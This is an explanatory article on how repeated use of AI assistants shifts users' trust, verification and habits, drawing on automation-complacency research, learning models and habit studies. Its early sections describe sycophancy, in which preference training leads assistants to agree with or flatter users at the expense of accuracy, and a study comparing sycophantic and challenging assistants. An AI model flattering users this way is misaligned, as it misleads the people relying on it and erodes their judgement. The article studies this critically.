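# How AI Assistants Change Their Users' Expectations and Habits over Repeated Use

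## What does it mean for an assistant to change its users' habits?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot, is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions, write text or code and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. Developers adjust these assistants to suit their users, but users also adjust to the assistants. Someone who uses one day after day learns what it is good for, how much to trust it and how carefully to go over its answers.

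Suppose a paralegal starts using an assistant to summarise contracts. In the first week she opens every contract and compares it with the summary. By the tenth week she opens almost none. Some users describe a similar change. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. One engineer wrote in the second survey that half a year earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking", but another reported spending more time than before wondering whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure.

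The paralegal's story isn't enough to establish a decline, because it leaves out whether the assistant got better in those ten weeks, whether she decided to stop checking or stopped without deciding to, and whether she would still catch a bad summary if she looked.

### How users and assistants shape each other

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method of fine-tuning, in which developers collect people's judgements of answers and fit a "preference model" that predicts what people will favour. Training then uses the preference model's scores as a reward, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers now also use synthetic examples that follow written rules of conduct, but human feedback is still central. Because people often like agreement, training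 on their preferences can produce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Timing is also a problem, because most ratings record what someone thought just after reading. Sharma and colleagues (two of the four are at Anthropic, which makes Claude) found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. This may mean that short-term approval is a poor guide to people's interests or, as the researchers acknowledge, that people have a fairly robust desire to defer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated answers during two weeks of ordinary use and later rated them again. When their ratings of trust, accuracy and clarity changed, they mostly fell. A study of eight people,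 largely doing homework, can't establish how common this is. The drop is easy to explain, though, because people can't tell whether an answer such as a recipe is any good until they have tried it.

Meanwhile, the user learns from the assistant's regular behaviour. The assistant nearly always answers, and its answers are immediate, fluent, usually correct and often agreeable. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an assistant for literature reviews, suggests that fluency, responsiveness and confident, well-structured output may make users feel less need to check. About 35% of its 63 participants reported high trust in unchecked summaries after a short interaction, even though the interface made them stop at checkpoints. The study did not vary fluency, so the causal link is conjecture.

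What users learn from a model can in turn change the model. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) borrows the term "criteria drift" for how people's standards change as they see a model's outputs. Those same people may then supply the next round of ratings. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, call the two-way process "bidirectional human-AI alignment". Few researchers have studied both directions at once. A review, *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), counted eight works on systems adapting to people, twelve on people adapting to systems and seven on mutual adaptation.

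The two sides also move at different speeds. A user learns something from every answer, whereas developers retrain at intervals on the pooled feedback of many people, so one paralegal's thumbs-up hardly matters. Memory changes that. As Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out, an assistant that keeps information from one session can use it to shape the next, and a mistaken assumption persists as easily as a useful preference. (A session is one continuous period of use, such as a single conversation or coding run.)

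### Four things that can change

**Expectations of the assistant** are the most obvious. The paralegal comes to expect a summary within seconds and expects it to be right. An engineer in Vella and Blincoe's second survey wrote, "AI coding Assistants are my first source of information." Users can also learn from experience to expect little. Long-term users in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) assumed an output was wrong until they had checked it, and one stopped using language models to find research papers after too many of the papers did not exist.

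**Deference** means giving up one's own answer or judgement in favour of the assistant's. It is narrower than reliance, which means acting on an assistant's output, whether or not one trusts it. If the paralegal uses the assistant's summary of a contract she hasn't read, she is relying on the assistant. If she has read the contract and believes the notice period is sixty days, but writes thirty because that is the figure in the summary, she is deferring to it. Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is not in itself a harm. For example, it is usually sensible for children to defer to their parents.

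**Questioning and verification** are different acts, though they are often discussed together. Questioning means asking the assistant for reasons, evidence or alternatives, or challenging its answer. Verification means checking an output against a source, a test or one's own reasoning before using it. Someone who types "are you sure?" and accepts the reply has questioned the answer without verifying it. It is also possible to verify without questioning, for example by checking the answer against the contract it describes. A long exchange may contain neither, as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees admitted of follow-ups that amounted to "this did not work, fix this". In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a four-week study of people judging news stories with a chatbot's help, 14 participants (21%) shifted from active judgement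 towards passive acceptance. One of them knew that a story needs checking against several sources but said the chatbot had done that part, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

**Expectations carried over to other people or to oneself** are harder to observe. A person used to instant, patient agreement may start to find colleagues slow or contrary, and may also think less of their own unaided work. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), which adapts a questionnaire about dependence on language models, argues that habitually handing judgement to a fluent machine can raise the standard by which people measure their own competence. This habit is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using an outside tool to reduce the mental work of a task. In the three-wave survey *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026),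 daily AI use rose from 76.2% to 95.7%, while confidence in verifying answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%. The paper treats the fall as a decline in the ability to verify, which doesn't follow, because a few encounters with plausible errors could leave someone less confident but better at checking.

### Trust, reliance and habit

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals, although the outcome is uncertain and a failure would hurt them. They distinguished trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. On their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to action, but circumstances can intervene, so an operator who trusts a machine may not use it because they have no time to switch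 it on.

Circumstances can also lead people to rely on an assistant they don't much trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 140 of 202 software developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that AI agents produce. A developer who merges such code without reading all of it is relying on it, whether or not she trusts it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was socially easier to approach.

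A questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of what people do. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) makes this point about research on explainable AI. People's reports of their own behaviour can also be wrong. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they verified everything accepted a language model's summaries uncritically.

Calibrated reliance, which is what matters in the end, means relying on the assistant when it is right and on oneself when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting its output when it is wrong and one could have done better without it. Two older terms describe ways this happens. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect contrary evidence, as when the paralegal sees a different renewal date in the covering email but still goes with the summary. Complacency is monitoring an automated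 system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for, as when she never opens the email. People can also rely on automation too little. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

A habit is a response that forms through repetition and that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation. The paralegal may paste summaries into the file unchecked out of habit, or she may have decided to because the assistant has gone two months without a serious mistake, the contracts are routine, and she has better things to do with the afternoon. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. A contract worth fifty times the usual amount could reveal the difference, because she would probably check the summary if she had made a deliberate decision but might not if she was acting out of habit.

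Dissanayake and colleagues heard about both deliberate and unnoticed cases of accepting AI output unchecked from their twelve interviewees. One wouldn't use AI output directly for high-priority tasks but accepted it readily for minor work. Another knew they were skipping the evaluation and called it a problem of discipline. A third, when busy, "might not even realize" it was happening. People are bad at noticing their own inattention, so the interviews probably capture the deliberate cases better than the unnoticed ones.

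The distinction also matters for remedies. Designers sometimes add friction, an extra step or delay meant to make the user think before accepting an output. Friction may interrupt a habit, but it is mostly a nuisance to someone who has sensibly decided that a check isn't worth making. Neither kind of user learns from ordinary use what they could still do alone. To find out, researchers need a withdrawal test, in which they take the assistant away and measure what people then do.

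### When checking less is the right response

Suppose a check takes the paralegal ten minutes and always finds a mistake if there is one, and a mistake that slips through takes five hours to fix. If one summary in ten has a mistake, each check saves an average of thirty minutes of repair work, so she should check them all. If a better model lowers the rate to one in a hundred, each check saves an average of only three minutes and still takes ten, so she should stop checking routinely.

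If a missed mistake would take her fifty hours to fix, checking would be worth her time again, even with the better model. Even when checking everything isn't worthwhile, she or someone else has to keep checking a few of the model's outputs to know its error rate.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, accepts that people can sensibly copy the verdicts of an assistant they have found to be always right. But he worries that people who copy get less practice at judging and may do worse later without help, which the arithmetic leaves out. Whether that loss matters depends on the skill. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as a loss of power over one's life when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Li and colleagues rightly say that to identify harm, an assessment has to specify an adverse outcome and examine its relationship to AI use. A drop in checking doesn't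 meet that requirement without information about errors, stakes or lost skill.

### Three explanations of any trend

Suppose the paralegal's firm tracks how often its staff open the contract behind a summary, and the rate falls from 90% in week one to 30% in week ten. The same people may have changed their habits. The group of users may have changed, with careful staff giving up on the tool and enthusiasts taking their place. Or the product may have changed, because the vendor installed a better model or moved the link to the contract into a menu where fewer people find it. More than one of these explanations can be true.

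A change in how people use an assistant overall does not necessarily mean that individuals have changed their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while more complex work grew. This shift came mostly from newcomers, who arrived with different habits. The roughly 12,000 users whom the researchers followed individually changed very little. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10%, for example, and changes in the population as a whole were about three times as large as those within individuals. Hicke and Tomlinson measured wording, tasks and completion, so their result does not show that users' habits of checking answers are equally stable, and an average can hide people changing in opposite directions.

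In other cases, several possible causes are hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have shifted, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers do not claim to know which explains the increase. The trade publication The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's data about its coding agent Claude Code, attributes a rise in the agent's autonomy to a combination of growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. Comparisons of experienced users with beginners have a further problem, because the experienced group includes only people who kept using the assistant.

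Three kinds of study can pull these explanations apart to different degrees:

- A usage log can show what very large numbers of people did inside a product and, if it links their sessions, whether the same people changed, but it misses the check someone makes in another window.
- A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people at intervals, and so can show how individuals' reported behaviour and attitudes change, though not whether the product caused it.
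- A randomised multi-session experiment assigns people to different versions of an assistant by chance and follows them, and so can show whether the difference between versions causes a difference in what users do over time.

All three lose participants over time. Vella and Blincoe had 158 eligible engineers in their first survey but could match only 95 across both. They also admitted only current users of AI coding assistants, which excluded anyone who had stopped using the tools by the second survey. Still, their design can detect change in an individual, which the yearly Stack Overflow survey of developers cannot, because it samples different people each time. Even a short experiment loses participants. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, 999 of the 1,107 people who completed the first daily session completed all five.

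Randomly assigning people to different assistants lets researchers test whether one changes habits more than another, but only if they compare the groups directly. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) includes a three-week experiment with a sycophantic, a balanced and a challenging assistant. Use of the assistant for subjective personal questions rose somewhat in all three groups, and a direct test found no significant difference between their trends (p = 0.99). The rise was statistically significant only in the sycophantic group (r = 0.62, p = 0.03), but that is not enough to conclude that flattery makes people more dependent.

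## How do people learn when to stop checking?

In the calculations about contract summaries, the assistant's error rate was known. In practice, the paralegal has to estimate it from the outputs she has checked, then use that estimate to decide whether to check the next one. Even if she does both sensibly, she can stop checking too early and never find out.

### Learning from each result

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with an error-correction rule called the delta rule:

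new estimate of reliability = old estimate + *a* × (outcome − old estimate)

Reliability here means the chance that an output is right. The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The learning rate, *a*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single result moves the estimate. With *a* = 0.1, someone who thinks an assistant is right 70% of the time raises that estimate to 73% after a success and lowers it to 63% after a failure. Surprising results move the estimate most. An estimate of 95% rises by only half a point after a success but falls by nine and a half points after a failure.

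The main alternative is Bayesian counting. The learner treats their initial opinion as a number of imaginary observations, adds the real ones, and divides the successes by the total. If the opinion "70%" is worth ten observations (seven successes and three failures), one real success makes it eight out of eleven, or 73%, much as before. But each new result counts for less as the total grows. After ninety real observations, a failure lowers the estimate by at most a point, whereas under the delta rule it still takes off a tenth of the estimate. Counting gives old and new results equal weight, which is right if reliability never changes, but the delta rule favours recent results, which suits a product whose developer keeps replacing the model.

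In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared these and other models using three earlier experiments, in which 240 students classified ships on a simulated maritime display. For each ship, a student picked one of six classes, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. The student also used a slider to estimate the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct. Each student did this 120 or 160 times. In seven of the eight conditions, the automation's true reliability changed partway through without warning, in one case from 90% down to 30% and back.

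The researchers fitted seven learning models, and a baseline with no learning, to each student's judgements. A two-speed version of the delta rule did best in seven of the eight conditions, on a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. In this version, a person keeps one estimate that updates slowly and another that updates quickly. They normally use the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ a lot, which is a sign that something has changed. The slow learning rates averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, and the fast ones between 0.11 and 0.44. But people differed a lot. Among the students whose data clearly favoured one model, plain counting best described at most 9% in any condition, while the no-learning baseline best described between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition.

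Those students had one task, and the automation's errors were unrelated to the kind of ship. An AI assistant may be good at grammar and poor at case law, so its users should estimate its accuracy separately for each task. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people only partly do so. They gave 240 people a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. People who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher tended to start the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

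Within each task, people's estimates moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayesian counting implies. This may not conflict with the strong effect of recent results in the ship experiments, because Biswas and colleagues' participants saw only ten results per task, and counting also calls for large steps early on. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of the reported estimates did not change at all after feedback. People were more likely to change their reported estimate when the result was surprising. Those who left the slider where it was may still have learned something, because a person whose estimate rises from 80% to 80.5% may not bother to report it.

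### From an estimate to a decision

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

check when (1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *r* is the estimated reliability, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* is the time and effort a check takes.

Suppose the paralegal also has the assistant copy dates and fees from short letters into a register. Her estimate *r* starts at 0.70, and she learns by the delta rule with *a* = 0.1. A check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through takes twenty minutes to fix. At first a check saves her 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 minutes on average, so she checks every letter. Each success raises *r* and reduces the saving. Checking breaks even at *r* = 0.9375. After fifteen observed successes in a row, her estimate reaches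 0.938 and she stops checking.

If the assistant is really right 90% of the time, she is making a mistake by not checking. Without checks, she loses an average of 2.0 minutes per letter to errors. With checks, she would lose an average of 1.4 minutes, with one minute spent checking and 0.4 lost to errors she missed.

She was lucky rather than careless, and her luck wasn't very unusual. Because her checks miss one error in five, the assistant appears to be right 92% of the time, and the chance that her first fifteen letters all look correct is about 29%. If she finds an error just before she would have stopped checking, another ten letters in a row that look correct will bring her back to the same point. Nearly anyone who follows these two rules for long enough will stop checking this assistant, although they shouldn't.

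How soon people stop checking depends heavily on how they learn. Someone with a learning rate of 0.03, typical of the slow estimates in the ship experiments, would stop after 52 successes in a row. At 0.35, typical of the fast estimates, they would stop after four. A Bayesian counter who treated the initial 70% as worth ten observations would stop after 38.

Real users don't switch from always checking to never checking at an exact point. In Trattner's model, people gradually become less likely to check as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and more likely to check as they grow more confident in their own ability to judge evidence. Users can also choose how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can catch more errors by spending more effort, over one round of checking or several, so that *d* and *c* rise together.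 The loss *L* is probably the hardest to estimate. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which calculates when to interrupt an AI agent for confirmation, counts only lost time, but notes that money, risk and emotional toll also matter.

The formula is a good guide to when checking is worthwhile, but it is less certain whether it also predicts what people do. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that researchers have largely assumed, rather than directly tested, that trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. Most of the evidence comes from systems that give a single recommendation, which the user often can't check at the time. A chatbot user can look something up in seconds, and might do so routinely even with an assistant they trust.

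### When checking stops, so does the evidence

Some errors are obvious, such as code that won't run, but others, such as a wrong date in a register, go unnoticed unless someone checks. Once the paralegal stops checking, she learns only about the obvious ones. If she treats unchecked letters as no evidence either way, her estimate stays at 0.938. If she assumes they are correct unless she hears otherwise, it rises to 0.978 after ten more letters. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, and otherwise get a noisier signal biased towards optimism.

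As a result, too much trust lasts longer than too little. If the paralegal's estimate is too low, she keeps checking, and the checks correct it. (Someone who gives up on the assistant altogether does no more checks, so their low opinion stays.) If her estimate is too high, she stops checking and won't find out unless she happens to notice an error. Such an error lowers her estimate to 0.844 and she starts checking again, but she stops after nine letters without errors.

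Spot checks would help more, though slowly. Checking one letter in ten at random takes an average of six seconds per letter, but with this assistant it would find an error only about once in 125 letters. That would be enough to notice a collapse in quality but not to tell 90% reliability from 94%. The problem is that the checking rule counts only the error a check might catch in the current letter, not what the check would teach her about the next hundred.

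*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what people learn when they can't see results. In the third experiment, 420 students answered thirty reasoning questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then got advice on five of them. About half discussed the five questions with a language model, and the rest saw a one-line hint for each. For each student, the advice on the first four questions either always supported the right answer or always supported a wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had felt very sure of.

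Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Of these, 67% gave in to the advisor on the fifth question if it had been right on the first four, and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Four wrong answers did not make the advisor any less persuasive to students who got no feedback. Among them, 38% gave in if it had been right and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

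In an earlier experiment without feedback, the students rated the always-wrong advisor as being wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but these doubts did not affect their decisions. On the last question, they adopted the always-wrong advisor's view 89% of the time, against 90% for the always-right advisor.

Jones and colleagues told the students not to use outside sources and instructed the model to be persuasive. Their experiments therefore show what happens when people have no results to learn from, but not how often users put themselves in that position. Users often lack clear feedback in ordinary life anyway, because the results of career or diet advice come late and have many causes, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. People can sometimes recognise a bad adviser without feedback, for instance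 when the adviser guesses a year that is centuries out. Jones and colleagues suggest that a model's fluent explanations may make such mistakes harder to spot.

### First impressions and the expectation of flawless machines

The starting estimate also matters. If the paralegal had begun at 0.95 instead of 0.70, she would have skipped the check on the first letter. Many people seem to start high. When they received no feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' study relied heavily on the advisor from the first conversation, and their reliance did not change systematically in later ones.

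Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe a "perfect automation" schema, the expectation that machines don't make mistakes. People who hold it may react so strongly to an error that they underrate a machine that is good but imperfect. The delta rule accounts for some of this without assuming any special attitude to machines. If someone estimates a machine's reliability at 0.95 and has a learning rate of 0.1, it takes eleven successes to make up for one failure.

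What people hear about a system also affects their initial expectations of it. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an automated aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. Participants who had heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who had heard 90% estimated it about correctly. Trattner's model treats a stated figure as a certain number of observations, so its influence fades as real observations accumulate. But the model is for training in which a correct explanation follows every answer. In ordinary use, someone who believes an inflated claim may never make the observations that would correct it. *When Should Users Check?* warns that optimistic messages based on benchmarks can lead people to stop verifying altogether.

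First impressions can persist even when people see every result. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 online workers judged whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, a hard task because the split was always 51 to 49. An automated assistant made a recommendation in each of 300 trials, and the workers learned the right answer after each one. The assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten trials, the workers rated how far they could trust the system.

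The group that started with a perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust followed the changes in reliability. By the end, the workers whose assistant had become no better than chance still trusted it more than the workers whose assistant had just been right fifty times in a row. The delta rule can't explain this, because even at a slow learning rate of 0.03, the starting estimate would lose almost 80% of its weight in the first fifty trials.

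In the ship experiments, by contrast, people's estimates did follow reliability, though with a lag. The researchers' questions may explain the difference. Strickland and colleagues analysed forecasts of the next recommendation, which people gave after every ship, whereas Holland and Neyedli asked for general agreement that "I can trust the automated system". A general attitude may well change more slowly than a forecast. With only 80 people, Holland and Neyedli could also have missed a modest shift in trust. Still, participants' accuracy in their study rose and fell with the assistant's reliability, most sharply in the group that began with a perfect assistant, which suggests that this group kept following it as it got worse. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency, which researchers had long studied in people who monitor automated systems.

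### How a choice becomes a habit

The paralegal has so far made a decision about every letter, but after some months she may do so no longer. In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, Wood and Neal (2007) describe how people who repeat a rewarding action in a stable setting gradually come to associate the action with the setting, until the setting alone triggers it. Someone might start buying a newspaper with their morning coffee because they want the news, and later buy one simply because they see the barista.

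Accepting an assistant's output meets every condition for this process. The cue is always the finished entry appearing in the same place on the screen. The action is one click, which the paralegal repeats many times a day. The reward is immediate, since she gets to the next letter a minute sooner. A missed error rarely causes trouble, and when it does, the trouble may come weeks later and affect a colleague. Wood and Neal suggest that rewards can also make the cue itself motivating. In one study they cite, monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light came on. After several days of training, their dopamine response occurred when the light came on and no longer when they got the juice.

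Experiments with rats show that a habit can outlast the reason for it. A rat that has recently learned to press a bar for food soon stops if experimenters make the food unpleasant. A rat that has practised for much longer keeps pressing, at least for a while. Similarly, if the paralegal hears that the vendor has installed a worse model, her estimate may fall well below 0.9375, and if she is still deciding letter by letter, she will start checking that day. If accepting has become a habit, she may believe the news and still accept letters without checking. The missing evidence keeps her estimate too high, and even a corrected estimate may not change her habit.

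A user can still override a habit. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) found that a familiar setting activates habitual responses whatever a person's goals are, but people can also act on a habit while pursuing a goal. According to *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, changing people's intentions has little effect on the memory behind a habit, and changing the rewards or disrupting the cues works better. Wood and Neal describe students who moved to a new university and lost everyday habits, such as reading the newspaper, when the setting for those habits changed, a loss that the students' intentions didn't explain.

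Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, measured how long a habit takes to form. They asked 96 volunteers to choose a healthy behaviour, such as eating fruit with lunch, and to do it once a day after the same cue for 84 days. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic it felt. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

automaticity = plateau − gap × e^(−*k* × day)

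The gap is the distance between the starting level and the plateau, and *k* sets the speed. The curve climbs quickly at first and then levels off. It fitted well for 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. Those 39 took a median of 66 days to reach 95% of their plateau, with a range of 18 to 254 days. The longest times were projected beyond the end of the study. At the median value of *k*, half the rise took about 17 days, so a new user's first weeks may matter most, for prompting patterns as well as for checking.

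Missing a day lowered automaticity by an average of only 0.29 points on a 42-point scale. This suggests that checking carefully for one afternoon won't undo a user's habit of accepting whatever the assistant produces.

The 66 days can't simply be applied to AI assistants. Lally and colleagues' volunteers wanted the habit, performed the behaviour once a day and rated themselves. The paralegal may accept forty outputs a day without wanting to form any habit, and because the researchers modelled days rather than repetitions, their results don't show whether more repetitions a day would form a habit sooner. The kind of action may matter too. People who chose exercise took a median of 91 days, against 65 for eating and 59 for drinking, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. *Time to Form a Habit*, a review that includes later research, also reports stronger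 habits for drinking water than for exercise. If simple actions become automatic more easily, clicking "accept" should become automatic more easily than opening a letter and comparing the dates.

Not every lasting change is a habit. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, argues that habit formation may be neither necessary nor sufficient to sustain a change in behaviour. The paralegal could go a year without checking a letter because she decides every morning not to, based on the same out-of-date estimate of the assistant's error rate. In that case, telling her the true rate might be enough to make her start checking again.

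## What did research on automated monitoring and decision aids find?

Pilots and control-room operators had the paralegal's problem decades before chatbots existed. They had to catch the rare failures of machines that were nearly always right, while also doing other tasks. Psychologists studied how well people do this, mostly in simulators, where the experimenter decides when the machine fails and can count the failures that people catch.

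The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still rely on those operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person can't keep a close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date understanding of the process, which operators lack if they haven't been running it. The remaining failures also tend to be unusual ones that the designer didn't foresee. As automation improves, operators therefore become less prepared for its failures and need more training.

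Researchers now call this the "out of the loop" problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) gives the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 as an example. The crew were preoccupied with a red light, and none of them noticed that the autopilot was off and the plane was gradually losing height.

### Does steady automation make people less watchful?

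Bainbridge's paper was an argument rather than an experiment. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested part of it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

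After about 20 minutes, the people with a constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than the people with a variable one. The constant condition included poor routines as well as good ones, which suggests that consistency itself, and not just high reliability, lowers vigilance. The result would also fit the two-speed learning that Strickland and colleagues found, since a routine that keeps changing keeps surprising people. The level of reliability matters too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

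When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference, so boredom can't be the whole explanation for missed failures. At least in half-hour sessions, people missed failures when they had something else to attend to.

### Errors of omission and commission

People using an automated aid can make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment they published in 1999, which Skitka also describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

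Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students also had an aid that displayed a message when an event needed a response and showed which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid gave a correct message for about 88, no message for about six and a wrong message for about six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

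The students' average numbers of correct responses are below. For the six events without a message, any response counted as correct because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct message | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no message | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong message | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

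The students gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six, so they did better with it overall. However, they missed 41% of the events the aid did not flag, while students without an aid missed only 3% of them. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the errors are. In a cockpit, two missed warnings could easily outweigh the benefit of eleven quicker button presses.

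Students often made commission errors, following an average of 3.9 of the six wrong directives even though the accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (r = −0.44), but commission errors were more strongly correlated with agreeing that the aid had allowed them to off-load responsibility for the gauges and markers (r = 0.66). The students answered these questions afterwards, and some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. Still, people can evidently underrate a machine and follow it too much at the same time, which a model based only on estimated reliability wouldn't predict.

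### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. In Merritt and colleagues' summary of the account, people with both manual and automated tasks shift their attention towards the manual ones. This is often reasonable, because the manual tasks won't get done otherwise, but it leaves nobody watching the automated task when it goes wrong. On this account, a decision aid's message can have a similar effect, because it saves people the trouble of looking at the evidence themselves.

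Eye-tracking evidence partly supports the account. Operators who missed failures looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But people still missed failures when researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, so looking at a display isn't enough to catch them.

The attention that automation frees doesn't always go to other useful work, either. Skitka's students steered no better with the aid than without it, and found the work just as difficult. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler of pilots approaching an airport. When the pilots had nothing to do at the controls, higher levels of automation led them to think more about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that complacency and mind wandering are linked, but say the evidence doesn't show which comes first.

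### Do expertise, instructions or a second person help?

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

A second experiment in Skitka's report supports much of this. In it, 144 students flew the simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. The experimenters told some students that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

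Neither the second person nor the "Verify" message made a significant difference to either kind of error. Crews who had to verify every directive still followed an average of 3.3 wrong ones out of six, against 3.8 for crews who could verify but didn't have to, a difference that could be due to chance. The only training that clearly helped was teaching crews about the two kinds of error, which reduced the average to 2.6 but did not reduce omission errors. With only 96 crews divided among so many conditions, the experiment could have missed modest benefits.

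Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared warning people about an aid's failures with letting them experience some. In their study, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis. They still didn't check all of it, and the training didn't eliminate the risk of following a wrong diagnosis. The result makes sense if people learn reliability from results, as the delta rule assumes, because seeing one failure changes their estimate more than a warning that may not register at all. But the study was small, and it doesn't show how long the benefit would last if the aid then gave correct diagnoses for months.

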